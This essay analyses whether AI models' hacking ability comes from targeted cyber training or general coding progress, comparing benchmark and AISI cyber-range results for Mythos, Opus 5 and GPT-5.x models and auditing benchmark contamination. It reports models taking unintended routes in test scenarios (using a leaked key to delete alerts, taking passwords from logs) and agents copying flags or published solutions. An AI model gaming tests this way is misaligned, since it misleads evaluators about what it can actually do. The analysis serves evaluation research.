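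A model's ability to write exploits may seem to appear suddenly because the task has many steps. Cheng and colleagues report that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability both to turn vulnerabilities into the components of an exploit and to combine those components into a complete attack. Such an attack fails if any step fails. If a hypothetical exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, the model will complete about one exploit in a thousand. If its reliability at each step rises to 90%, it will complete about 35% of them. Real steps are not equally hard or independent of one another, but the example shows how ordinary progress on each step can look like a sudden new skill.

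OpenAI's disclosures give some independent support to the view that hacking ability is a by-product of other training. If GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI trained directly to find vulnerabilities, all three earlier jumps on capture-the-flag challenges happened without such training. However, OpenAI draws these challenges from public competitions, so the models may have seen solutions during pretraining. The company also listed much stronger cybersecurity capabilities among the results of optimizing GPT-5.2-Codex for coding, so the last of those jumps may not have been entirely incidental.

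### The case for targeted training

Some people suspect that Anthropic used hacking exercises in Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. They have no inside knowledge, and they can be right only if Anthropic's denial is false or very narrowly worded. Their reasoning is still worth considering because it would apply to any developer with a strong coding model.

Larger pretraining runs tend to make a model somewhat better at everything, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make it dramatically better at the tasks it is trained on, as happened with competition mathematics and then with software engineering. Mythos Preview improved more at hacking than at most other things, which looks like the result of training on hacking tasks. But the ten-step example shows that a model's success rate on a long task can jump without any training on that task, so the uneven improvement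 doesn't settle whether Mythos Preview was trained to hack. It would help to know whether it made similar jumps on other long tasks where one mistake causes failure and which nobody had reason to train on.

The claim that hacking suits this kind of training is better supported. Checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one, and a program can do it. Carlini and colleagues chose to look mainly for memory bugs partly because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects illegal memory access automatically. They reported 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. Their five tiers of severity could also be used to give partial credit in training. A model that almost never produces a complete exploit gets almost no reward from a pass-or-fail check, but it could still learn if it were rewarded for causing a slightly worse crash than before.

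Longer attacks are harder to grade. In OpenAI's Cyber Range test, a model has to break into a simulated network and reach a goal. In a scenario about avoiding detection, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts, found a key left in a log, used it to delete the alerts and then retrieved the hidden string it was looking for. In another, it was supposed to exploit faulty encryption but got the password from a logging service. OpenAI had not intended either route and closed both. The model then found the encryption flaw as intended, but it never solved the detection scenario. If these had been training exercises, the grader would have rewarded the model for finding faults in the exercise. Some of that reward would still have reflected real hacking ability, since real networks also leak passwords into logs.

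The last part of the argument is that a company with good hacking evaluations already has most of what it needs for hacking training. This seems right. Anthropic regularly runs its models against the same thousand or so open-source projects and grades the crashes on a fixed scale. To use this setup for reinforcement learning, it would only have to feed the grades back into training. Training on those projects would spoil the evaluation, because Anthropic could no longer tell whether a high score reflected general skill or practice on them. It could avoid this by building the training exercises from some of the many other open-source projects.

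Anthropic had the means to train Mythos Preview to hack, and hacking suits the method, but neither fact shows that it did. Other models may provide better evidence. If hacking exercises matter more than a model's size or general ability, smaller open-weight models trained on such exercises should reach Mythos Preview's level. If they stay far behind despite that training, the by-product reading will look stronger.

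### What direct training did for GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex comes closest to a public test of what direct training achieves, because OpenAI says it trained this model to find vulnerabilities and implies it did not train the earlier ones that way. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave it up to 1,000 tool calls per attempt, a web search tool and a high reasoning setting. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* judged it "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

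OpenAI's system cards give the scores for all three models, and for GPT-5.5, which Irregular tested later:

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% | 98% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 75% | 72% | 92% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% | 54% |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly below both of its predecessors on vulnerability research, where training in finding vulnerabilities should have helped most. It also completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer, multi-stage attacks. Irregular found that the model often identified a plausible way in, but then lost track of what it was doing or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

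The comparison could have missed a real gain. Irregular ran the two older models in its own scaffolding but ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, where it may have worked less well. Models also had to retrieve a hidden string to succeed, so one that had become better at spotting flaws but not at exploiting them would have earned few extra points.

OpenAI's results are mixed. Its launch post for GPT-5.3-Codex reported a score of 77.6% on capture-the-flag challenges, up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the system card published the same day describes no material change. A difference in scoring could explain the discrepancy. In the system card, a model passes a challenge if any of 12 attempts succeeds, while the launch post doesn't give its scoring method. If training made the model more reliable at challenges it could already solve occasionally, its average score would rise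 while its best-of-12 score stayed flat.

On CVE-Bench, where a model tries to break into web applications with known types of flaw, the score rose from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes.

The clearest gain was on the Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. Three of the 12 were scenarios that no earlier model OpenAI tested had completed. In one of these, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functioned and attack it. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses. Another required the model to keep control of a machine over unreliable connections, which depends more on persistence than on skill at finding vulnerabilities. Gains of that sort could easily have come from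 general training on long tasks.

These results suggest that the direct training had a small effect on hacking skill, at least as these tests measure it. OpenAI may have done only a little of it, or aimed it at spotting flaws in source code so that users could fix them. Either way, we can infer very little about how much a model's skill increased from the fact that its developer "directly trained" it.

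The results are also mild evidence that OpenAI's training did not inflate scores on Irregular's challenges. Practice on hacking exercises is the most obvious way to inflate a hacking score, and it would help with challenges in Irregular's format, but there was no general rise in the scores. More training, or training on exercises closer to the test, might have inflated them.

Two months later, GPT-5.5 scored 92% on vulnerability research and solved 7 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4. Its average success rate on those challenges was 26%, up from 9%. This was a much larger improvement, though the training section of GPT-5.5's system card doesn't mention cyber training. The improvement could reflect better general ability, more direct training that OpenAI hasn't described, or both.

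### Why "not explicitly trained" is a weak statement

Ordinary coding data includes a lot of security work. A common way to make a coding exercise is to take a software project as it stood before some change, ask the model to make the change, and run tests the model can't see. OpenAI uses this format in Monorepo-Bench, an evaluation built from its own code, and the same format works for training. Many changes in a real project's history fix security flaws.

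Suppose that one such change added the missing length check to the C program described earlier. The hidden test would enter a 200-character name and pass if the program didn't crash. A model rewarded for passing that test would learn to repair a memory vulnerability, although nobody had labelled the exercise as security. If the exercise also asked the model to reproduce the fault before fixing it, the model would have to construct the input that crashes the program, which is the first step in writing an exploit. A developer could include thousands of these exercises and still truthfully say that it had not explicitly trained the model to hack.

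Requests from users are just as hard to classify. OpenAI points out that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code may want to patch them or to attack a system that runs the same code. A developer couldn't remove everything that teaches hacking without also removing much of what teaches careful programming.

Anthropic's statement is more informative about exploits than about bug-finding, because Mythos Preview improved most at exploitation. If Anthropic's account is accurate, that improvement is a striking case of spillover from general coding, reasoning and persistence, since exploitation is the part of hacking that ordinary coding work covers least.

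To make such a statement meaningful, a developer would have to report whether any training task rewarded the model for finding or exploiting a vulnerability, and whether it had removed security fixes from its coding exercises. It would also have to report whether hacking scores influenced which version of the model it chose, since companies that regularly test for hacking have many opportunities to choose based on the results.

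### Hacking skill as a product

Hacking skill sells, because the people who defend software need to find its flaws before attackers do. This weakens the asymmetry argument, which gets much of its plausibility from the idea that developers put effort into what sells. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.2-Codex as a model for both software engineering and defensive cybersecurity. It also offers Codex Security, which looks for vulnerabilities in customers' code and proposes fixes. OpenAI says that between March and June 2026 the tool scanned more than 30 million code changes across more than 30,000 codebases, and that human reviewers marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. OpenAI also has a programme that lets security companies build GPT-5.5 into their own products.

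Anthropic initially released Mythos Preview only to industry partners and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software. Defensive work was among the model's first uses, whatever part hacking played in its training.

Developers who sell to defenders also have a motive to improve their models' attack skills. A security team with many reports of possible flaws wants to know which ones an attacker could use, and the most convincing evidence is a working exploit. OpenAI gave the example of a request for an exploit of a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with a further request to attack a live target, and it broke into a test service.

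The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber suggests that OpenAI has begun to act on this motive, though the size of the effect is unclear. The model scored higher than GPT-5.5 on three security benchmarks:

- 85.6% against 81.8% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities
- 69.8% against 63.1% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests the discovery of vulnerabilities in complex software
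- 39.5% against 25.95% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits

The biggest gain was in writing exploits, which is also what GPT-5.5 is most likely to refuse to do. Some of the gain may therefore come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. OpenAI compared the full version only with ordinary GPT-5.5. Comparing it with the May preview would help separate the two effects, because the preview was also permissive but OpenAI did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's intentions are clearer, since it has said that it expects to offer defenders "even more cyber-capable models in the future".

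Developers have a stronger commercial motive to train some hacking skills than others. Defenders will pay for a model that finds and confirms flaws, but fewer of them need one that can hide inside someone else's network. OpenAI still blocks help with stealth even for most verified defenders. In Irregular's tests, the score for evading detection stayed between 52% and 54% across four models, while the score for vulnerability research rose to 92%. This fits Epoch AI's "contingent" account, which holds that skills nobody pays for improve more slowly.

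The evidence is thin, because Irregular's setup changed between models and refusals may have lowered the evasion scores. GPT-5.5 also passed an evasion scenario on the Cyber Range that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed. Still, if any part of hacking is untargeted, it is more likely to be evasion than finding vulnerabilities, which OpenAI has openly trained for and sells as a service.

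## How much hacking skill appears when cyber training is left out?

Anthropic says it deliberately kept hacking tasks out of the training of two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 still improved substantially at these tasks, and attributes this to the model becoming more capable in general. Claude Mythos 5, which followed Mythos Preview in June 2026, is better than both at exploiting software flaws. Only vetted partners can use it. The public version, Claude Fable 5, is the same model with extra filters on hacking and biology.

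The three models form a rough natural experiment. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, direct cyber training can't explain any gain in hacking skill from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are close in general ability, so the gap in their hacking skill might show how much cyber training adds, but only if Mythos 5 received such training.

### What the tests ask

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers five hacking tests. Anthropic ran them with its external filters switched off, though the model could still refuse.

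ExploitBench tests models on 41 since-repaired flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build an exploit. Sixteen "flags" mark its progress, from triggering the flaw to running any code it chooses. Each model made five attempts per flaw in each of two setups, for a total of 410. In one setup, the testing software prompted the model to continue if it gave up early. The grader replays each exploit with the program's memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by reusing a memory address that worked once.

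In the Firefox 147 test, the model gets 50 categories of crash that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in that version. It has to pick a promising one and develop it into an exploit that copies a secret file. Control of a processor register earns half credit. The target is only the browser's JavaScript engine, running without the sandbox that would normally contain an attack. Each model made 250 attempts.

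In OSS-Fuzz, the model must also find the flaw. Anthropic took about 830 entry points from 228 open-source projects and gave the model a fully patched version of each program, with no hints about where to look. Causing a memory crash scores 0.2, and gaining control over what the program does next scores 1.0.

CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, depends more on planning. The model has to coordinate many dependent steps on a simulated network that includes monitoring software and simulated employees, and recover when something goes wrong. Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, so solutions are unlikely to have leaked into training data. Anthropic used nine of the scenarios.

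In ExploitGym, a model must write a working exploit for each of 869 known flaws in Chrome's engine, the Linux kernel and other software, starting from an input that triggers the flaw. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per flaw, but Anthropic makes no such claim for the six-hour version. Each model also judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, so the same judge did not check both models.

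### A steep rise without cyber training

The table gives Anthropic's results for the other four tests. The last column divides Opus 5's result by Mythos 5's.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 relative to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, average solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 72% |
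| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 59% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives Opus 4.8's success rate on OSS-Fuzz as 61.5%. This looks like a mistake, because Opus 4.8's own system card gives 61.5% as the share of targets on which the model failed to score.

Opus 5 produced almost fifty times as many full exploits as Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, and six times as many on Firefox. If Anthropic trained neither model on cyber tasks, this is a large spillover from other training. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI did train to find vulnerabilities, made no such jump on Irregular's tests. Whether a developer trained a model to hack therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much its hacking skill will rise.

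Opus 5 also showed much of the skill that had made Mythos Preview alarming less than four months earlier. With the keep-trying prompts, it averaged 10.14 of the 16 flags on ExploitBench, compared with 9.90 for Mythos Preview. It scored on 79.4% of OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 76.7% for Mythos Preview, but reached the top score on only 4 targets, compared with 12. These results make Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview's skill was a by-product more plausible. If Anthropic could produce most of that skill in Opus 5 while avoiding cyber tasks, it might have produced all of it in Mythos Preview without explicitly training on them.

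Some of the rise could be measurement error. Opus 5 may have read about some of the flaws in ExploitBench and the Firefox test during pretraining, because they had already been patched and its knowledge runs to May 2026. The gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was much smaller, about 9 points, on CyScenarioBench, whose scenarios are private and new. But CyScenarioBench tests a different skill, so its smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean the other gains are inflated. The success rate also doubled on OSS-Fuzz, where having read about known flaws would help much less because the model gets patched software and no clues.

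One premise of the asymmetry argument is that nobody optimizes dangerous abilities. That may well be true of Opus 5 in the narrow sense, but its hacking skill still rose sharply, and the rise showed up in Anthropic's tests. Such a rise could surprise people even if the tests of Opus 4.8 had been accurate.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Opus 5 found at least one flaw in nearly as large a share of OSS-Fuzz targets as Mythos 5 did, but fell furthest behind on the number of complete exploits. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but not nearly as good at exploiting them.

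The Firefox results show where the difference arises. They also include Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, the model before Opus 4.8, though Anthropic's statement about avoiding cyber tasks doesn't cover Opus 4.7.

| Firefox 147 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register control or better | 35.2% | 68.8% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| Full exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
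| Full exploits as a share of attempts with register control or better | 3% | 13% | 60% | 82% | 98% |

Opus 5 gets a foothold about as often as the two Mythos models, but it turns fewer of its footholds into full exploits. Mythos 5 turned 221 of its 225 footholds into full exploits, and Opus 5 turned 131 of 218.

Small gains in reliability compound over many steps, so a difference of this size doesn't require a separate skill that only Mythos 5 has. If ten equally hard steps lay between register control and a full exploit, Opus 4.8 would need about 81% reliability at each step to finish 13% of the time. Opus 5 would need 95% to finish 60% of the time, and Mythos 5 would need 99.8% to finish 98% of the time. If Anthropic's account is right, the jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 shows that such gains can come without cyber training.

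The evidence that Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at *finding* flaws is weaker than it looks. Anthropic cites the Firefox results, but in that test the model starts with crashes that another model found. The remaining evidence is OSS-Fuzz, on which Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 all scored between 76% and 80%. The three models may be equally good at finding flaws, or the test may no longer be able to separate them because any strong model can solve the easier four fifths of the targets and the rest are extremely hard.

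Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offers some support for the view that finding flaws had become easy before Mythos Preview. It cites a startup's claim that even small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. It also reports that Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Developers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on the code. Epoch AI adds that no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code still leaves room for higher scores, though OSS-Fuzz may come closest.

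We would expect this pattern if hacking skill came mostly from coding, which trains bug-finding more thoroughly than exploit-writing. So leaving out cyber tasks probably reduces a model's skill at finding bugs very little. It may reduce the model's skill at exploiting them more, although how much depends on what Anthropic did differently with Mythos 5.

### A different result on simulated networks

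The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found no clear gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on its cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where the model starts with access to one part and must work its way to a goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic reprints AISI's findings word for word.

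Opus 5 completed the whole attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview each completed it in 6 of 10. AISI estimates that this 32-step attack would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

A second corporate network, "Doing Life", has some basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine. No model AISI tested has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any other model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Only Mythos Preview has completed "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system, but Opus 5 averaged more steps on it than Mythos 5 or Opus 4.8. AISI judged that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks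 that they already had access to.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the tests measure different skills. AISI's networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker has to discover how these weaknesses connect, keep track of what it has learned and carry on for a long time. Opus 5 should be good at this, since Anthropic reports its largest gains over Opus 4.8 in coding with tools, computer use and long professional tasks. ExploitBench and the Firefox test require precise control over a program's memory, a narrower skill that ordinary software work uses very little.

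CyScenarioBench doesn't fit this explanation well. It also tests long attacks on simulated networks, but Mythos 5 led on it by 13 points. Its scenarios may be harder to navigate than AISI's ranges. They include monitoring that responds to the attacker and constraints that the model must respect, whereas the defences on AISI's ranges record an intrusion without acting on it. But CyScenarioBench has only nine scenarios, so two or three that happened to suit Mythos 5 could account for most of its lead.

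AISI's samples are small too. If two models each had a 70% chance of completing "The Last Ones", their success counts over ten attempts each would differ by two or more nearly half the time. The results of 8 and 6 therefore neither show that Opus 5 is better nor rule out a moderate advantage for Mythos 5. The range is also becoming too easy to separate the best models. The Decoder describes Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as having saturated AISI's test environment, and an attack that strong models usually complete doesn't measure how much better one of them is at harder attacks.

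AISI tested early checkpoints of both Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which are versions saved partway through training, so the released models may differ. This probably doesn't explain the similarity, because both models were tested at an early stage and further training usually makes a model more capable. For example, an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones", while the checkpoint that partners received succeeded in 6 of 10.

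AISI's results therefore narrow Anthropic's conclusion. Opus 5 seems to be worse than Mythos 5 at building difficult exploits, but an attacker may not need them against a network with weak security. Leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training may have made almost no difference to such an attacker.

### Did Mythos 5 have cyber training?

We can attribute the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 to cyber training only if we know that Mythos 5 received some. Anthropic's wording suggests that it did, since the company would have had little reason to announce that it avoided cyber tasks for the Opus models if it had avoided them for every model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes Opus 5's weakness at chaining exploits partly to the missing training, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate.

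But Anthropic hasn't confirmed it in the training or hacking sections of Mythos 5's system card. Neither section mentions cyber tasks, and the training section describes the same broad sources as the one for Opus 5. Anthropic also said it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview, the closest relative of Mythos 5, for its hacking skills.

Another possibility is that the Mythos models received only incidental cyber training. Ordinary coding exercises include many security fixes, which Anthropic may have left in for the Mythos models and filtered out for Opus. It could then truthfully say both that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack and that it "intentionally avoided" cyber tasks with Opus 5. The gap between the models would measure the effect of this incidental security work. In Opus 5's system card, however, Anthropic makes only the weaker claim that it "did not deliberately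 train" the model on such tasks, which is compatible with leaving in every security fix.

Opus 5's strength at coding is the best reason to think the gap involves hacking skill in particular. Anthropic reports that it beats all other models on the software engineering test Frontier-Bench and comes within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, another coding test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. If Opus 5 matches that model at coding but falls well short of it at writing exploits, the difference is presumably in skill specific to hacking.

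A difference in model size could produce a similar pattern. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how large these models are, but thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* describes Mythos as larger than the Opus models. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which would fit a smaller model, though companies set prices for many reasons. A larger model might have an advantage only on the hardest tasks, where a single mistake can cause failure, and none on coding tests that both models do well on. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 in biology research and has important limitations on long, autonomous research tasks. If Opus 5 struggles with long, difficult work in several fields, its weakness at exploitation doesn't need an explanation specific to hacking.

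Differences in model size are less of a problem when comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5. Anthropic charges the same for both, which is weak evidence that they are about the same size. The comparison also doesn't depend on anything Anthropic did with Mythos 5, so conclusions drawn from it are more reliable.

How much of Opus 5's hacking skill arose without cyber training depends on how the model learned what it knows. Anthropic says Opus 5's training data include synthetic data from other models, but doesn't name those models. If Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 wrote some of the worked solutions, Opus 5 could have picked up some of their technique without attempting a single hacking exercise. For instance, Mythos 5 might have learned to reason very carefully about memory by writing exploits, and Opus 5 might then have trained on thousands of its solutions to ordinary bugs. In that case, some of the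 improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would come indirectly from cyber training. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and Anthropic makes the same statement about synthetic data for Mythos 5.

Refusals could also explain part of the gap with Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested, and turning off external filters doesn't remove refusals trained into the model. The effect is probably small on these tests. The prompts urging the model to continue raised Opus 5's average on ExploitBench from 9.62 flags to 10.14, and Mythos 5's from 10.44 to about 10.8, so neither model often gave up early. On Firefox, Opus 5 reached register control in 87% of its attempts, so it could have refused at the outset in at most 13%.

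Anthropic produced most of these numbers itself, including those on tests that outsiders designed. It has an interest in the result, because it released Opus 5 to the public with looser filters than Fable 5 and assured readers that Opus 5 didn't advance the frontier in dangerous capabilities. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 looked most alike in the outside test, which AISI ran. I wouldn't infer that Anthropic understated Opus 5's skill, since AISI measured something different.

 

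CyScenarioBench scores also differ between publications. Epoch AI lists the scores from Anthropic's launch post for Mythos 5 as 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8, while the later system card lists 47.0% and 24.4%. Anthropic may have used a different set of scenarios. The models rank in the same order in both, but the two scores for Mythos 5 are about 10 points apart, which is more than the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Only scores from the same publication are therefore safe to compare.

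### How far ahead of trend?

Another way to look for targeted training is to measure how far a model's score is from the historical trend. In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit-building, into one index. Epoch then fitted a straight line to models' scores since early 2025 and measured how far above it the newest models scored.

Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both models were probably ahead of trend, but the intervals overlap, and Mythos Preview's is wide. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and a test of attacks on cryptocurrency contracts.

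Other comparisons put the two models closer together. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on AISI's expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributes the apparent tie partly to tests that used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

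If hacking skill were purely a by-product of general progress, it should keep rising at about the same rate relative to that progress. A model far above that trend must have gained something extra, and practice at hacking is an obvious candidate. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* reasons in roughly this way, and doubts that a research breakthrough or a larger pretraining run was the main cause of the jump in hacking skill.

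A model can also be above trend at hacking because it is above trend at everything. Thezvi reports that Mythos Preview rose above the trend on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's general Capabilities Index, and considers this unsurprising for a larger model. To isolate the effect of cyber training, we would have to subtract the model's general lead over the trend from its hacking lead.

Developers were already training some models on hacking tasks during the period the line covers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, so the line doesn't forecast what happens without cyber training. A model with an ordinary amount of such training could fall exactly on the line. A model with none could fall below it, or above it if its general capabilities were strong enough.

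The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview help rule out size as the whole explanation. According to Epoch AI, the early one was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability and the April one was much stronger. Size presumably didn't change between them, so the later training must have added a lot. That training could have included hacking exercises, or just more practice at coding and other long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the wider rise in hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. But AISI can't tell from its tests what the developers trained the models on.

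Opus 5 came out too late for Epoch AI's June index, but its results suggest how far a model can get ahead of the trend without deliberate cyber training. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in early April, so the trend would reach its level in about November. Opus 5 came close to that level on ExploitBench and AISI's ranges in late July, which would put it roughly 3 months ahead on those tests, about as far as GPT-5.5 was on the full index. Opus 5 would probably do somewhat worse on the full index, since it still trails Mythos Preview at some kinds of exploitation. If Anthropic's account of Opus 5's training is right, a lead of a few months is weak evidence that a developer taught its model to hack.

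## Do cyber scores hold up against real systems?

Coding benchmarks are the best-documented case of misleading test scores. OpenAI audited two of them in 2026 and stopped recommending both. Hacking tests share some of their weaknesses, but they also have an unusually strict outside check, because someone who finds a flaw in real software can report it to the software's maintainers and see whether they fix it.

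### What OpenAI found in the coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed the 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed. In most of the flawed problems, the hidden tests require a detail that isn't in the description, such as the name of a function.

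Flaws of this kind make scores too low. They affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

The scores were inflated because the models had seen some of the problems or their fixes in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem, and all three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, that added about 6 points to its score. Exposure may also have helped on the fair problems, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how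 much.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found less exposure and no model that could reproduce a complete fix from memory. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Most of these again have tests that are too strict, but some have tests so limited that an incomplete fix passes. Engineers identified this second problem as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's automated review.

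The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If between 23% and 25% of the tasks were impossible to pass fairly, as the two reviews imply, no model should have scored above about 77%. In that case, some models must have guessed, remembered or copied what the hidden tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding models copying solutions from the projects' histories. However, an independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the unsolvable share at 15 to 24%, and at the lower figure a model could score 80.3% fairly.

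Some errors therefore raised coding scores and others lowered them. The inflation we can estimate from OpenAI's figures is several points, too little to explain most of the models' progress.

### Competition problems with published answers

Many hacking tests reuse problems from public capture-the-flag competitions, whose players often publish their solutions afterwards. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five competitions that were still running, before solutions were published. The agents solved 6.3% of these problems, compared with 14.4% of the problems in NYU CTF Bench, a collection from 2017 to 2023.

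The live competitions may have been harder, and the three models were old ones, such as GPT-4.1. But when Lee and colleagues gave two of the models the old problems again and told them not to use prior knowledge of the challenge, the number solved fell 29%, from 49 to 35 out of 360 attempts. The instruction may also have discouraged the use of some legitimate knowledge, so remembered solutions probably explain slightly less than the full drop.

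As in coding, test scores are inflated because the answers were available to train on. This affects published scores too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's capture-the-flag test, on which GPT-5.2-Codex and its predecessors made their sudden jumps, is a filtered subset of NYU CTF Bench.

An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. When Lee and colleagues added web search to one agent, its score on the old problems rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to copy a flag or use a published solution. Looking up answers inflates the score, but optimization causes this only if training rewarded the habit, which it could easily do. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points to a published training set for hacking agents that accepts any run that ends with the right flag, without checking how the agent got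 it.

Estimates of how often models take such shortcuts vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a US government review that found cheating in about 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of 40 competition problems, and another audit that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Milner and colleagues applied a stricter standard to six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on four benchmarks. They checked whether each run's record contained an actual exploit. It did for only 62 to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark, and counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17 to 23%.

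That drop is larger than the true inflation. Of roughly 1,056 recovered flags, human reviewers judged that the models had worked out 115 by reasoning alone, which is a legitimate way to solve a cryptography puzzle. They attributed only nine to memory of the training data. The true number is probably higher, because the reviewers would have counted a model that remembered a published method and carried it out as exploiting the target.

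### Scores near the maximum

Saturation can hide differences between strong models, as on AISI's ranges, but it does not mean their scores are inflated. The high scores may be accurate, though they set only a lower limit on what the models can do.

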